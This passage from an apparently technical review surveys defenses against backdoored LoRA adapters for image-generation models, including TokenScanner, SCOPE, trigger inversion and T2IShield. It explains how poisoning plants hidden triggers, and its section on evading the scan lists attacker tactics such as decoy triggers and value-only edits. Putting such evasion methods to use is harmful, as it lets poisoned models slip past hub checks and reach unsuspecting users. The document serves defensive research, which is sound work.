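Here ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the LoRA's changes to the key and value projections in one cross-attention layer, and the bars denote a vector's length. Multiplying the two lengths increases the contrast between words, since a word with three times the usual response in both projections gets nine times the usual score. Taking the median across Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16 cross-attention layers prevents one unusual layer from determining the result.

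If the LoRA changes the text encoder, the scanner also measures how far each entry's vector moves:

S_T(w) = ‖h′(w) − h(w)‖

where h′(w) is the vector with the LoRA loaded. The published description is inconsistent here. The printed formula for the text-encoder score takes a maximum, while the accompanying prose says median. The choice matters for a word whose vector moves a lot in one template and hardly at all in the others, since a maximum would give it a high score and a median a low one. The median fits better with the U-Net score, so the formula is probably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the scanner should try both.

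At this point the scanner has one long list of scores for each part of the model that the LoRA changes. It reduces each list to a single number by adding up the highest scores and comparing two totals:

R = (sum of the a highest scores) ÷ (sum of the 4a highest scores)

The default is a = 5, so R is the top five scores' share of the sum of the top twenty. R is close to 1 when five or fewer entries score far higher than the rest, and it is 0.25 when all twenty scores are equal.

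Ratios from the U-Net and the text encoder may have different typical ranges, so the scanner converts each ratio to a percentile among ratios from clean reference LoRAs. Liu and Zhang used 200 of these. The scanner flags a file above the 90th percentile. It also lists the highest-scoring vocabulary entries in order, as candidates to type into a prompt.

Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of the reference files largely determines the false positive rate in advance. A tenth of the reference files lie above the threshold by definition, and new clean files of the same kind should exceed it about as often. Chance alone would move the rate by a couple of percentage points, because only 20 reference files lie above the threshold. The 10.95% that Liu and Zhang measured on public LoRAs is therefore close to the 10% implied by their threshold, and the informative result is how many backdoored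 files the scanner catches at that threshold.

The scan should take little computing time. Liu and Zhang timed the prompt-level variant of their method at 0.00093 seconds per prompt on one RTX 4090 graphics card. At that rate, 198,000 sentences would take about three minutes, and processing many at once should cut the time further. For LoRAs that change only the U-Net, a hub could compute the base model's vectors once and reuse them. For a LoRA that changes the text encoder, the hub would have to run the sentences through the altered encoder.

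### What the ratio measures

The table gives the ratio for some invented score patterns. The second column uses the default a = 5, and the third uses a much larger setting.

| Scores across the vocabulary | R with a = 5 | R with a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries equal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One entry at 10, the rest at 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Five entries at 10, the rest at 1 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Five entries at 10, the rest at 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
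| 900 entries at 10, the rest at 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the third row, the top five scores add up to 50 and the top twenty to 65, so R is 0.77. Doubling every score would leave R unchanged, so R does not depend on the overall strength of the LoRA. It does depend on the other words' scores. In the fourth row, the five strong entries are as strong as before, but the other words score higher, and R falls to 0.40.

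The last row matches a failure that Liu and Zhang report. They tried the scanner on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two image models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. The test files used either Rickrolling, with a Cyrillic or Greek "o" as the trigger, or PoisonLoRA's task injection, with "sks" or "pass=9071" as the trigger. With a = 5 and a 10% false positive rate, the scanner caught every backdoored file for each trigger except "pass=9071", and it always ranked those other triggers among its top five candidates.

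For "pass=9071", high scores spread over more than 900 neighboring entries in the vocabulary. The top twenty were therefore about equally high, and the ratio looked like that of a LoRA with no trigger. Liu and Zhang raised a to 1,000 and caught all these files again. In the invented example, the top 1,000 scores then include the whole cluster and add up to 9,100. The top 4,000 add up to 12,100, so the ratio is 0.75.

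Making a = 1,000 the default would not solve the problem, because a trigger with five strong entries is almost invisible at that setting (third row, ratio 0.26). A defender who does not know the trigger would have to scan at several settings and flag any file that stands out in at least one scan. Each extra setting adds false positives, so two settings at the 90th percentile could flag up to a fifth of clean files. Liu and Zhang found that a = 5 was the best compromise for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but caution that other models may need a different value.

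### Results on 1,680 files

Liu and Zhang's main test used 840 public LoRAs and 840 backdoored ones. The backdoored LoRAs came from seven attack settings, with 120 from each: two variants of Rickrolling, one of VillanDiffusion, the object and style versions of MasqLoRA, and PoisonLoRA's concept hijacking and task injection.

The scanner detected 96.55% of the 840 backdoored files and missed 29. Most of the misses were VillanDiffusion files, of which it caught only 96 of 120 (80%). Across the other six settings, it missed only about five files in 720. The 840 files are less varied than their number suggests. The VillanDiffusion files combine five triggers with 24 targets, so the scanner would also miss exactly 24 files if it failed on one trigger and caught the other four. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat 80% as the rate for VillanDiffusion triggers in general.

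Liu and Zhang's ablation tests, which changed one part of the method at a time, suggest why VillanDiffusion is harder to detect. Replacing the ratio with either the single highest U-Net score or the average of the top five caught more files, including all the VillanDiffusion ones. But VillanDiffusion's large training set raises scores across the board, so a scanner that used raw scores would partly be detecting the size of the training set, which in the real world is no sign of a backdoor. The ratio avoids this problem, but it loses some of the signal when background scores rise along with the trigger's, as in the table's fourth row. Liu and Zhang chose the ratio despite its lower detection rate.

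The same worry applies to the whole test, because researchers made all the backdoored files and hobbyists made the public ones. Any consistent difference in how the two groups train could let the scanner separate their files without detecting the triggers. To check this, Liu and Zhang trained 120 clean LoRAs for each attack setting except task injection, which they left out because it edits an existing file. The clean LoRAs used the same configuration as the backdoored ones but no backdoor objective. The scanner flagged none of them.

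The controls comprise six groups of 120 files, 720 in total. With no false positives among 120 files, the true rate in that setting could still be as high as about 2.5%. The controls are good evidence that the backdoor itself raises the ratio, and that rank, training length and software do not. They are weaker evidence about false alarms on a hub, where files vary much more than controls trained to one recipe. About one in nine public LoRAs produces a concentrated response without any known backdoor.

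Liu and Zhang also report how often the scanner finds the trigger itself. A trigger token was the top candidate for 751 of the 840 backdoored LoRAs (Hit@1, 89.40%) and among the top five for 835 (Hit@5, 99.40%). Since only five files had no trigger token in the top five, at least 24 of the 29 that the scanner failed to flag still had one there. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the verdict, and someone checking a single LoRA by hand should look at the candidates even if the file passes.

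The obvious way to confirm a candidate word is to type it into a prompt, but the pictures need to be compared with the base model's. Chen and colleagues found that DreamShaper with no LoRA loaded drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of 500 pictures when the prompt contained "sportswear", because the model associates the two. Ten pictures would usually be enough to tell this from a poisoned LoRA that adds the logo more than 90% of the time. If the target appears in only about a tenth of pictures, as the phishing link did with one LoRA when the activation word was missing, none of the ten would show it about one time in three.

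Liu and Zhang also compared their scanner with two detectors designed to judge individual prompts. GrainPS, from *Fine-Grained Prompt Screening*, splits a prompt into pieces and checks whether the cross-attention projections of its main object words still match the words' meanings. NaviT2I, from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses variation in neuron activity.

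GrainPS and NaviT2I do not search for a trigger, so Liu and Zhang gave both the true one, a large advantage because a defender with an unknown file would not have it. The comparison shows how clear each method's signal is once the trigger is in the prompt, but it does not show that a hub could use GrainPS or NaviT2I to check files. TokenScanner's signal was also not the clearest in every case. In Liu and Zhang's separate tests on single prompts, NaviT2I did better than the prompt-level variant of TokenScanner on the style version of MasqLoRA.

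### Words near the trigger also work

The list of candidates usually contains more than the trigger. Liu and Zhang found that many of the other high-scoring entries lie close to the trigger in the text encoder's space. Some mean nearly the same thing, and others share a spelling or a root. Most of these neighbors set off the backdoor when used in prompts, and so did most fragments of the trigger. They conclude that a backdoor affects a region of the vocabulary around the trigger.

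This follows from the sums above. Suppose a neighbor's vector is as long as the trigger's and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it (1 means they point the same way). The LoRA's response to the neighbor then includes 80% of its response to the trigger. The U-Net score multiplies two such responses, so the neighbor gets about 64% of the trigger's score, or 81% at a similarity of 0.9. The LoRA can avoid this only by learning a separate response that cancels the effect for that neighbor, which ordinary training doesn't encourage unless the neighbor appears in the clean captions.

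A word that gets 80% of the trigger's response should act roughly like the trigger in a LoRA turned down to 0.8. Chen and colleagues tested the phishing attack at that strength on five LoRAs. It succeeded in 96% of pictures with one and 90% with another, but only 4% with each of two others. The comparison is loose because turning a LoRA down weakens its response to every word, but it may help explain why most neighbors set off the backdoor and some do not.

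A wide trigger region helps a defender, since finding any word inside it exposes the backdoor. It also means that ordinary users may trigger the backdoor by accident more often than the published rates suggest. Chen and colleagues measured accidental triggering with captions drawn from a standard set of 50. If none of those captions contained a word closely related to the trigger, the near-zero rates don't measure what happens when a user types one.

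Words with no obvious relation to the trigger may also activate a backdoor. On a LoRA whose trigger was "sexy", Chen and colleagues found that the prompt "recovery, beating, statistics" produced fragments of text, one of which looked like part of a web address. The three words may each have had a weak effect that added up, or the clean captions may have left parts of the vocabulary unprotected. This is a single example, but Liu and Zhang's scan tests one vocabulary entry at a time, so it would miss such a combination unless at least one of its words scored highly alone.

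### Activation words

Repetition cannot explain the difference between triggers and activation words. In Chen and colleagues' concept hijacking, the activation word appears in both the clean captions and their poisoned copies, so it occurs about twice as often as the trigger. In MasqLoRA, the plain word "car" appears in the clean captions and in "cool car". If repetition decided the ranking, the activation word would come first.

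The scanner usually ranks a trigger token first, even when the file is built around an advertised subject or style. It did so in 751 of the 840 backdoored files. The advertised subjects and styles are in the 480 MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA files. Even if all 89 failures were among those, the trigger came first in 391 of them, or 81%.

The difference probably comes from training. An attacker needs the target to appear only when the prompt contains the trigger, so the training set includes examples with and without it, and the LoRA has to learn to respond to the trigger in particular. A style LoRA trains only on pictures in the style, with captions that all contain the activation word. Nothing in training limits the style to that word, so it can spread into the LoRA's response to every word. Chen and colleagues saw this in their tests, where pictures from a poisoned LoRA kept the style of the original,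 "Artem", even though the prompts left out its activation word.

This explanation also predicts that the scanner should wrongly flag clean LoRAs that contain several characters, each with its own activation word, or one character in several costumes. As with a backdoor, their captions include a particular word when the image shows the matching character or costume and omit it otherwise. These LoRAs ought to have a few sharply responding words and a high ratio, so they would be good candidates to explain the 92 public files that the scanner flagged. Sorting those files by number of activation words would be a simple test.

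### Were the clean files clean?

Liu and Zhang assumed the public LoRAs were clean because they were popular. Popularity is weak evidence when an attacker can imitate a popular file. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues uploaded harmless lookalikes that gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours.

If some of the public files contain hidden triggers, the published results are likely to understate the scanner's performance. If the scanner flagged a backdoored file in the test set, that correct detection would count as a false positive. A backdoored file among the 200 references would tend to have a high ratio and push up the threshold, making other backdoored files harder to catch. Someone could check the 92 flagged files directly by typing in the top five candidate words for each, 460 in all.

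A second problem, which has the opposite effect, is that popular files are probably better made than the average upload. A hobbyist who trains for too long on eight pictures may produce a LoRA that responds strongly to a few caption words, and the scanner would detect that concentration too. The false positive rate across all uploads to a hub could therefore be higher than 10.95%.

The reference set is thinnest for LoRAs that change only the text encoder, where Liu and Zhang had to rely on the 60 they trained themselves. LoRAs from one laboratory are likely to resemble each other more than LoRAs from 60 unrelated people. If so, the Rickrolling backdoors, which also change only the text encoder, may have stood out more clearly than they would among LoRAs on a hub.

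### Triggers with little or no training

An attacker might try to avoid leaving a mark by showing the trigger only a few times. Attacks seem to stop working under those conditions. Chen and colleagues varied the number of training samples and found that the phishing attack succeeded less than 30% of the time with five samples and nearly always with fifteen. The attacker can give the rare samples more weight instead. Lyu and colleagues do something similar by multiplying the error on poisoned pictures by

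w(t) = 1 + α·t/T

where t is the noise step, T the total number of steps and α a constant that they set. The factor is largest for the noisiest steps, which settle the overall layout of a picture. But multiplying the error also multiplies the vectors g in the sum, so ten samples at triple weight leave about the same mark as thirty ordinary ones.

The scanner missed at most about five of the 120 files made with PoisonLoRA's task injection, since it missed only about five files outside VillanDiffusion. Task injection looks like a harder case because it uses no pictures or captions, so Liu and Zhang's explanation that the trigger's mark comes from repetition in training captions does not apply to it. It edits an existing LoRA in about 17 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes to train an ordinary one in Chen and colleagues' tests.

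At each step, the edit shrinks the gap e between the layer's output for the secret string and the output it is meant to copy. The gradient of the squared gap with respect to the edited update ΔW′ is 2e·h_keyᵀ, where h_key is the secret string's vector. As in ordinary training, this is an outer product of two vectors, and h_key appears in it at every step. The trigger therefore gets more exposure than in any of the picture-based attacks, even though the edit uses no captions.

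The part of the edit that preserves ordinary responses can protect only text that resembles the prompts the attacker supplies, which are everyday descriptions. Other codes, digits and symbols get little protection, which may be why "pass=9071" raised the scores of 900 neighbors and "sks" did not.

### How an attacker could evade the scan

All seven attacks in the test predate this scanner, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker who has read the method can see several weak points in its formulas. No one seems to have tried this yet, so it is unclear how much exploiting each one would reduce the attack's success rate or picture quality.

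The simplest way for an attacker to evade this check is to add decoys. If five vocabulary entries score 10 and the rest score 1, the ratio of the top five scores to the top twenty is 0.77. If the attacker trains 15 more entries to score 10, the ratio drops to 0.25. The decoys could produce harmless content, such as 15 costumes for the advertised character, which would also make the LoRA more attractive. The highest score would still be large, so a defender could check raw scores along with the ratio, but raw scores bring back the problem with large training sets.

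The U-Net score also multiplies the key response by the value response, so if a LoRA changes only the value projections, the key response is zero and every word in the vocabulary scores zero. The score is also a median across 16 layers, so strong changes confined to seven of them would not raise it much. A defender could cover both cases by scoring keys, values and individual layers separately, but each extra score would add false positives.

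*LoRango*'s matched pair has no trigger word for the scanner to find. Phrase triggers are a smaller problem. MasqLoRA's triggers work only beside another word, as in "cool car", and the scanner tests each vocabulary entry alone, yet it missed at most five of the 240 MasqLoRA files. The change to "cool" alone was evidently large enough for the scanner to detect.

### Independent tests

TokenScanner is about a month old, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Liu and Zhang assembled or trained the backdoored files and chose the clean ones. They also set the default a = 5 on the same base model they used for their main test. The matched controls and the results on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA make it less likely that the method works only on their files. However, the tests on those two models used only four triggers, and one needed a different setting.

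Others can easily check much of the method, since the scores require only the LoRA file, the base model and the tokenizer, and a scan should take minutes on one graphics card. The most useful test would mix backdoored LoRAs made by someone else, with triggers unknown to the people running the scan, into a random sample of a hub's uploads rather than its most popular ones.

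## Recovering a hidden trigger by search

A defender can also look for evidence beyond TokenScanner's vocabulary scores. Loading a backdoored LoRA may push the model's vectors for two similar phrases apart, and a prompt containing the trigger will make the model draw something that the base model wouldn't. Researchers have also recovered triggers by optimization, adjusting a guess step by step much as training adjusts a network's weights. They have done this mainly for backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise, which is much easier to search for than words.

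### Comparing pairs of phrases

Lyu and colleagues propose a check called Systematic Semantic Probing for backdoors like their own MasqLoRA. The auditor takes the LoRA's advertised subject, such as "car", and pairs it with longer phrases such as "red car" and "cool car". For each pair, the auditor measures the similarity of the two phrases in the base model and again with the LoRA loaded, looking for the collapse in similarity that MasqLoRA causes. Lyu and colleagues call this collapse a "cliff-like drop".

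The numbers in this example are invented cosine similarities.

| Pair | Base model | LoRA loaded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car" and "red car" | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| "car" and "fast car" | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| "car" and "car wash" | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| "car" and "cool car" | 0.92 | 0.35 | −0.57 |

Only the similarity for "cool car" differs from the base model's. "Car wash" already had a low similarity in the base model, so an auditor who looked only at the third column would find it almost as suspicious as "cool car".

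MasqLoRA reliably causes this drop because the attack trains for it. Its added training term is

(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

where s_p is the similarity between the trigger's vector and the target's, and s_n is the similarity between the trigger's vector and the clean concept's. The second part is smallest when s_n is −1, so training pushes down almost exactly the number that the probe measures. An attacker might be able to soften the second part and choose a target close to the advertised subject, such as one make of car in place of another, so that the trigger's vector has less far to move. Lyu and colleagues' car experiments used a cat, a dog and a plane, which are all easy cases for the probe.

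Their evidence for the method is one figure, made on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares the base model, a benign LoRA and a MasqLoRA file. It shows convincingly that the drop exists in their attack, but they don't set a threshold or report true and false positive rates, all of which a hub would need. A harmless LoRA could also cause a large drop if it gives an ordinary word a special meaning, for example by using "summer" as the name of a character's costume. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens in public files.

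The probe also depends on the auditor's list of words. Lyu and colleagues guess that attackers will prefer common words to obscure symbols, and they advise checking common vocabulary around the LoRA's main subject. The guess fits attacks on ordinary users, but PoisonLoRA uses secret strings such as "pwd=234". PoisonLoRA also leaves the text encoder unchanged, so only a comparison inside the U-Net could reveal it, and only if the auditor tried the right string.

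Such a list could miss some of the triggers used in earlier research on whole models. Zhai and colleagues tested triggers including an invisible zero-width space, the sentence "I like this photo." and the made-up word "mignneko". They also tested "beautiful cat", which a list of common adjectives would catch. An auditor could extend the list to the tokenizer's whole vocabulary with modest extra computation, because the text comparison doesn't require generating images. The longer list would still miss whole sentences, and words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, unless one of the pieces had a strong effect by itself.

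### Searching for what a LoRA draws

A more direct approach is to generate pictures with and without the LoRA and search for prompts that make the two sets differ. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) presents CompCon, a method that does this for any two image models. Its evolutionary search keeps the candidates that score best, alters them and tests them again. In one example, it found that PixArt added flames to pictures when the prompt expressed strong emotion, while SDXL-Lightning did not.

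In their 2025 preprint *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark*, Sharma and colleagues search for a LoRA's "activation keys", the inputs that call up whatever it has learned, by repeatedly generating images. Liu and Zhang say this takes a lot of computation and point out that the method aims to find hidden concepts, not backdoors.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, a newer method that three of the researchers on that preprint also worked on. SCOPE avoids most image generation by using the LoRA's weights to choose which prompts to run. It needs only the LoRA and a compatible base model, with no description, activation word or example pictures.

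SCOPE relies on a standard way of splitting a matrix, the singular value decomposition. For a LoRA update ΔW and a text vector h, this gives

‖ΔW·h‖² = σ₁²(v₁·h)² + σ₂²(v₂·h)² + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are directions at right angles to each other and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are their strengths, largest first. SCOPE keeps the two strongest directions in each layer it examines and scores a word by (v₁·ĥ)² × (v₂·ĥ)², where ĥ is the word's vector scaled to length 1. A word with a match of 0.5 in both directions scores 0.0625, while one with matches of 0.7 and 0.1 scores only 0.0049. The product therefore favors words that fit both directions. A trigger that had a strong effect along only one direction would score badly here, although TokenScanner, which measures the size of the whole response, could still rank it highly.

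The search then has four steps:

1. SCOPE scores words from the tokenizer's vocabulary, longer words that it builds from two or three fragments, and 3,000 common phrases from a public collection of prompts. It does this separately for the text encoder and for two parts of the U-Net, and keeps the best 50 pieces for each.
2. It combines three pieces from each group into a prompt of nine pieces. An evolutionary search improves 48 such prompts over 100 rounds, using the weights to score them, and repeats the whole process three times.
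3. It draws five pictures for each prompt on a shortlist with the LoRA loaded, and five from the same starting noise without it. It drops any prompt whose pictures vary more with the LoRA than without it.
4. It ranks the remaining prompts by how closely their pictures resemble those from the other prompts, plus half of how much they differ from the base model's. It returns the top prompt with its pictures.

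Under SCOPE's published settings, the shortlist holds at most about 48 prompts, which require 480 images, or eight minutes at one image per second. Generating images for all 14,400 prompts that pass through the search would take 40 hours at the same speed, because it would require 144,000 of them. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the actual running time.

The score for each recovered prompt is the average cosine distance between the pictures it produces and reference pictures generated by the LoRA from its real activation word. Zero is a perfect match, and anything up to 0.3 counts as a success. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 LoRAs with readable activation words, SCOPE averaged 0.114. CompCon, adapted to compare a LoRA with its base model, averaged 0.475. PEZ averaged 0.183, even though it was given example pictures of the concept.

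The recovered prompts are mostly gibberish, but a moderator would still recognize the subject at once, especially with the pictures alongside. The prompt for a LoRA of Brad Pitt contained "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt", and the one for a watercolor style contained "watercolour" and "magical forest".

Most of the success came from using the weights. Removing the weight-guided search raised the average distance from 0.114 to 0.393, while removing the image stage raised it only to 0.130. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the two strongest directions with random ones, the distance rose to 0.334.

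### Why finding the concept can miss the backdoor

SCOPE looks for what Qiu and colleagues call the dominant hidden concept, the main thing the creator trained the LoRA to draw. This is the right target when someone uploads a LoRA of a real person under a vague title. But the main subject of a backdoored LoRA is the advertised one, so a successful search would return the sports car and miss the cat.

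The ranking in the fourth step makes this outcome more likely. Suppose that ten prompts survive, of which nine draw the LoRA's advertised car and one draws a cat. The following similarities are invented. The car pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.8 to the base model's ordinary cars, and the cat pictures have a similarity of 0.5 to all of them. Each car prompt then scores

(8 × 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 9 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.96

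and the cat prompt scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

SCOPE would return a car. The formula gives a lower score to a prompt that disagrees with the others, because such a prompt is usually an accident when the goal is to find the main concept. When Qiu and colleagues removed the agreement part of the score, the average distance rose to 0.208, worse than with no image stage at all. Someone looking for backdoors should therefore keep the outliers and examine them, which would mean checking more false leads. Qiu and colleagues did not try this. Their 164 test LoRAs depict people, anime characters and art styles. They say that a LoRA with several equally strong concepts may need repeated searches.

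SCOPE also does worse when the activation word is meaningless, as a secret trigger would be. Qiu and colleagues trained two LoRAs for each of 29 real or invented people, using the same pictures and settings but putting a readable name in one set of captions and an arbitrary string of letters and digits in the other. The average distance across Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL was 0.129 with names and 0.252 with arbitrary strings. The average for arbitrary strings was still below 0.3, but it was 0.358 for the invented people on SDXL.

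Even these results probably overstate how well the method finds secret strings. Every caption in those training sets also contained an ordinary class word, and the sets lacked the clean examples that keep a backdoor's effect close to its trigger, so the search could find the person through related words. SCOPE's word lists also exclude characters outside the basic English set, so the search never includes the Cyrillic letters in Rickrolling. The longer words contain only letters, so SCOPE cannot build "pwd=234" either.

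Qiu and colleagues tested one kind of evasion by training LoRAs with an extra objective that spread the learned effect over many directions, which should weaken a search based on the strongest two. The attack cut their measure of how concentrated the effect was by 89.8%, but only 4% of the LoRAs that still worked escaped detection. That 4% is probably a single file, because the results fit a test of 29 LoRAs in which 25 still worked and one escaped. The true escape rate could therefore be several times higher. The tested LoRAs also had one main concept and readable names, the conditions under which SCOPE works best.

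### Optimizing for a trigger in the noise

Some backdoors ignore the prompt. The attacker trains the model to draw a fixed target whenever the starting noise contains a particular pattern, such as a faint shape added to each random noise sample. This attack suits unconditional diffusion models, which draw pictures without any text. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three defenses for such models, called Diff-Cleanse, TERD and PureDiffusion. All three use trigger inversion, which means reconstructing the unknown pattern from the model. Liu and Zhang put an earlier method, Elijah, in the same family.

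A simplified version shows why the search is feasible. Let δ be the unknown pattern, a grid of numbers the same size as the starting noise, and let x(ε) be the picture the model makes from starting noise ε.

1. The defender draws a batch of random noises ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and starts with δ at or near zero.
2. The defender adds δ to each noise and runs the model.
3. The defender calculates an error, L(δ) = average of ‖x(ε_i + δ) − x(ε_j + δ)‖² + c‖δ‖², over pairs of noises. The first part is small when different noises give the same picture. The second, weighted by a constant c, discourages huge patterns that would simply break the model.
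4. The defender calculates how a small change in each number of δ would change L, moves δ a little in the direction that reduces it, and returns to the second step.
5. When δ stops improving, the defender generates new pictures with it. If they all show the same thing, and a similar search on a clean model finds no such pattern, the model probably has a backdoor.

Published methods use their own error measures. Running every round of denoising at each step of the search would be slow, so a practical version could measure the trigger's effect on the U-Net's noise estimate early in denoising. The methods also differ in what they do after recovering a trigger. According to Wang and colleagues, defenders analyze how the trigger shifts the model's output distribution, prune parts of the network or use adversarial training.

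This search can't recover a trigger that is a word in the prompt, because it changes only the starting noise. MasqLoRA's trigger, for example, works with almost any starting noise, so there is no noise pattern to recover.

The same procedure is harder to apply to the prompt because words are discrete. The defender can increase one number in δ by 0.01 and see whether the error falls, but there is no word 0.01 of the way from "cool" to "cold". The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with length, and three tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 can form about 120 trillion. The defender can instead optimize a text vector, which is a list of ordinary numbers, and then look for the nearest real words. But the result may fall between words, and the backdoor may not respond to the words around it.

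PEZ shows that gradients can still guide a search for words. But it starts with pictures of the concept it has to describe, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't know what the target looks like. The error measure above can't replace those pictures, because a prompt, unlike a noise pattern, often has a legitimate reason to make every picture look alike. A clean model asked for a plain white wall will draw much the same thing every time, and a LoRA's activation word is supposed to call up the same character. A text search therefore needs some other sign that a prompt is suspicious, such as a difference between the LoRA and its base model.

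When Liu and Zhang published TokenScanner, they knew of no earlier method designed to find backdoors and their triggers in image LoRAs without a triggered prompt. SCOPE is close to text-trigger inversion because it reconstructs a prompt from the weights, but its purpose is different.

### Recognizing a trigger once someone types it

*Backdoor Sentinel* does cover triggers in prompts, but it judges prompts as users submit them and does not recover the trigger. Wang and colleagues designed it for an auditor who cannot see the model's weights because the company running the model keeps them secret. The company instead hands over a log of the noise estimates that the denoiser produced for each picture. For a prompt c, the auditor calculates

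TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

which is the mean squared difference between the estimates at two neighboring steps. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. With an ordinary prompt, the estimates change smoothly from one step to the next. With a triggered prompt, the difference jumps at certain steps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the backdoor forcing the picture away from its normal path.

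The auditor uses 500 clean samples to learn the normal range at each step. For illustration, suppose clean prompts average 0.010 at some step, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A simple rule would flag any reading more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means any reading above 0.016, such as 0.030. Wang and colleagues found that this rule was not robust enough and replaced it with limits that adapt to the variance.

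In the reported tests, the full method improved average detection accuracy by 11% over earlier defenses across five backdoor attacks. A repair procedure then retrains the model only around the steps where the jump occurred, using variations of the flagged prompt. It stopped the backdoor in 98.5% of triggered samples on average. The repair does not need the exact trigger, because the flagged prompt contains it somewhere.

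Wang and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over defenses that reconstruct or locate the trigger and then erase it, because triggers vary so much that recovery is often inaccurate. Erasing a trigger can also damage the model when the trigger is an ordinary word. If a backdoor makes "dog" produce a zebra, erasing that link may also erase the model's knowledge of dogs. This objection matters less for a LoRA, because a user who discovers a backdoor can stop loading the file and keep an undamaged base model.

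*Backdoor Sentinel* can judge an unknown LoRA only if someone submits a triggered prompt, but it could still help at the end of a search. A defender with a list of candidate words could generate a picture for each and check its noise log, which might reveal a subtle target that a person looking at the picture would miss. Each candidate requires a full generation, so the list would have to be short.

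### What each approach requires and returns

Liu and Zhang report that TokenScanner takes about 0.4 seconds for a LoRA that changes only the U-Net, and 3.4 seconds if it also has to scan the text encoder. These times exclude loading and setup. None of the approaches in the table has a comparable published time for scanning one LoRA, so the cost column describes the work involved instead.

| Approach | What the defender needs | Main cost | What it returns | Which triggers it can reach |
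|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic Semantic Probing | LoRA, base model, advertised subject and a list of words | Comparing phrases; no pictures | Phrases whose similarity collapses | Words on the list, if they shift the phrase's meaning |
| SCOPE | LoRA and base model | A search through the weights, then up to about 480 pictures | One prompt and its pictures | Words for the LoRA's main concept, which is rarely the backdoor |
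| Noise-trigger inversion | The model's weights | Many rounds of optimization through the model | A pattern in the starting noise | Noise and image patterns, but not words |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Noise logs and 500 clean samples | One logged generation per prompt | A verdict on the prompt and the abnormal steps | Triggers in prompts that someone has already typed |

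## Checking prompts and images while the model is running

*Backdoor Sentinel* is one of several detectors that check each prompt when someone submits it. Their task is easier than finding the trigger, as a scanner must, because they only need to detect that a particular prompt affects the model abnormally. White-box detectors need the model's weights because they measure something inside it. Black-box detectors need only the prompts and finished pictures, so even a customer of an online image service could run one.

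### Attention maps that look alike

A token's cross-attention proportions across the image form its attention map, which shows where that word has the most influence. For a prompt such as "blonde man with glasses near beach", the maps for "glasses" and "beach" should highlight different areas.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2IShield* (2024), found that a trigger makes the maps of the other words resemble its own. (They are not the group behind *Backdoor Sentinel*.) Their explanation is that the trigger has to suppress the other words to force the model to draw its target. The simpler of their two detectors measures how much the maps differ:

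F = (1/L) · (‖M₁ − M̄‖ + ‖M₂ − M̄‖ + … + ‖M_L − M̄‖)

M₁ to M_L are the maps of the prompt's L tokens, each averaged over 50 denoising steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences across a map. If the maps look alike, each is close to the average and F is small. The detector flags a prompt when F falls below 2.5, the value that worked best on the two attacks tested, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

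Their other detector keeps more detail. It compresses each map to 20 numbers, calculates how those numbers vary together across the tokens, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The classifier needs labeled examples, and Wang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered prompts. The test prompts had different triggers and targets from the training prompts but came from the same two attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector works on other kinds of attack.

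The classifier reached an average F1 score of 88.9%, and the simpler detector 86.5%. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger. The VillanDiffusion models in this test were rank-4 LoRAs, so there is some evidence of how T2IShield performs on adapters. Detection was harder on these models. The simpler detector caught 95.8% of their triggered prompts, but about a third of the prompts it flagged contained no trigger.

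Wang and colleagues report that either detector takes about 10 milliseconds, not counting image generation, which has to finish before the maps are available. The check adds almost no time for a service that would generate the image anyway, but it cannot stop a bad prompt before generation finishes.

T2IShield can also locate the trigger in a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half and keeps a half whose image closely resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token remains. If neither half reproduces the image, it treats the flag as a false alarm. The method reached an F1 score of 86.4%, but it assumes that the trigger works without the rest of the prompt. A split between the two words of MasqLoRA's trigger, "cool car", would break that assumption.

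Three other detectors also use cross-attention:

GrainPS checks a prompt's main object words, so it suits an attack that makes "car" produce a cat. It should be less useful against an attack that adds a logo and leaves every object in place. GrainPS gives a yes-or-no result without a score, so it has no AUC.

Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), from the same researchers as T2IShield, tracks how the attention maps change during denoising, whereas T2IShield averages them over all the steps. DAA has two versions, DAA-I and DAA-S.

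SET, from *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes the strength of cross-attention and uses the model's response to distinguish prompts that contain a trigger from those that don't.

### Removing one word at a time

NaviT2I, the white-box method of Zhai and colleagues, measures how much the U-Net's activity changes when a word disappears from the prompt. It needs only one round of denoising, because the prompt has most of its effect at the start. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for an idealized model, the noise estimates for two different prompts differ by at most a constant times

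(1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ²))

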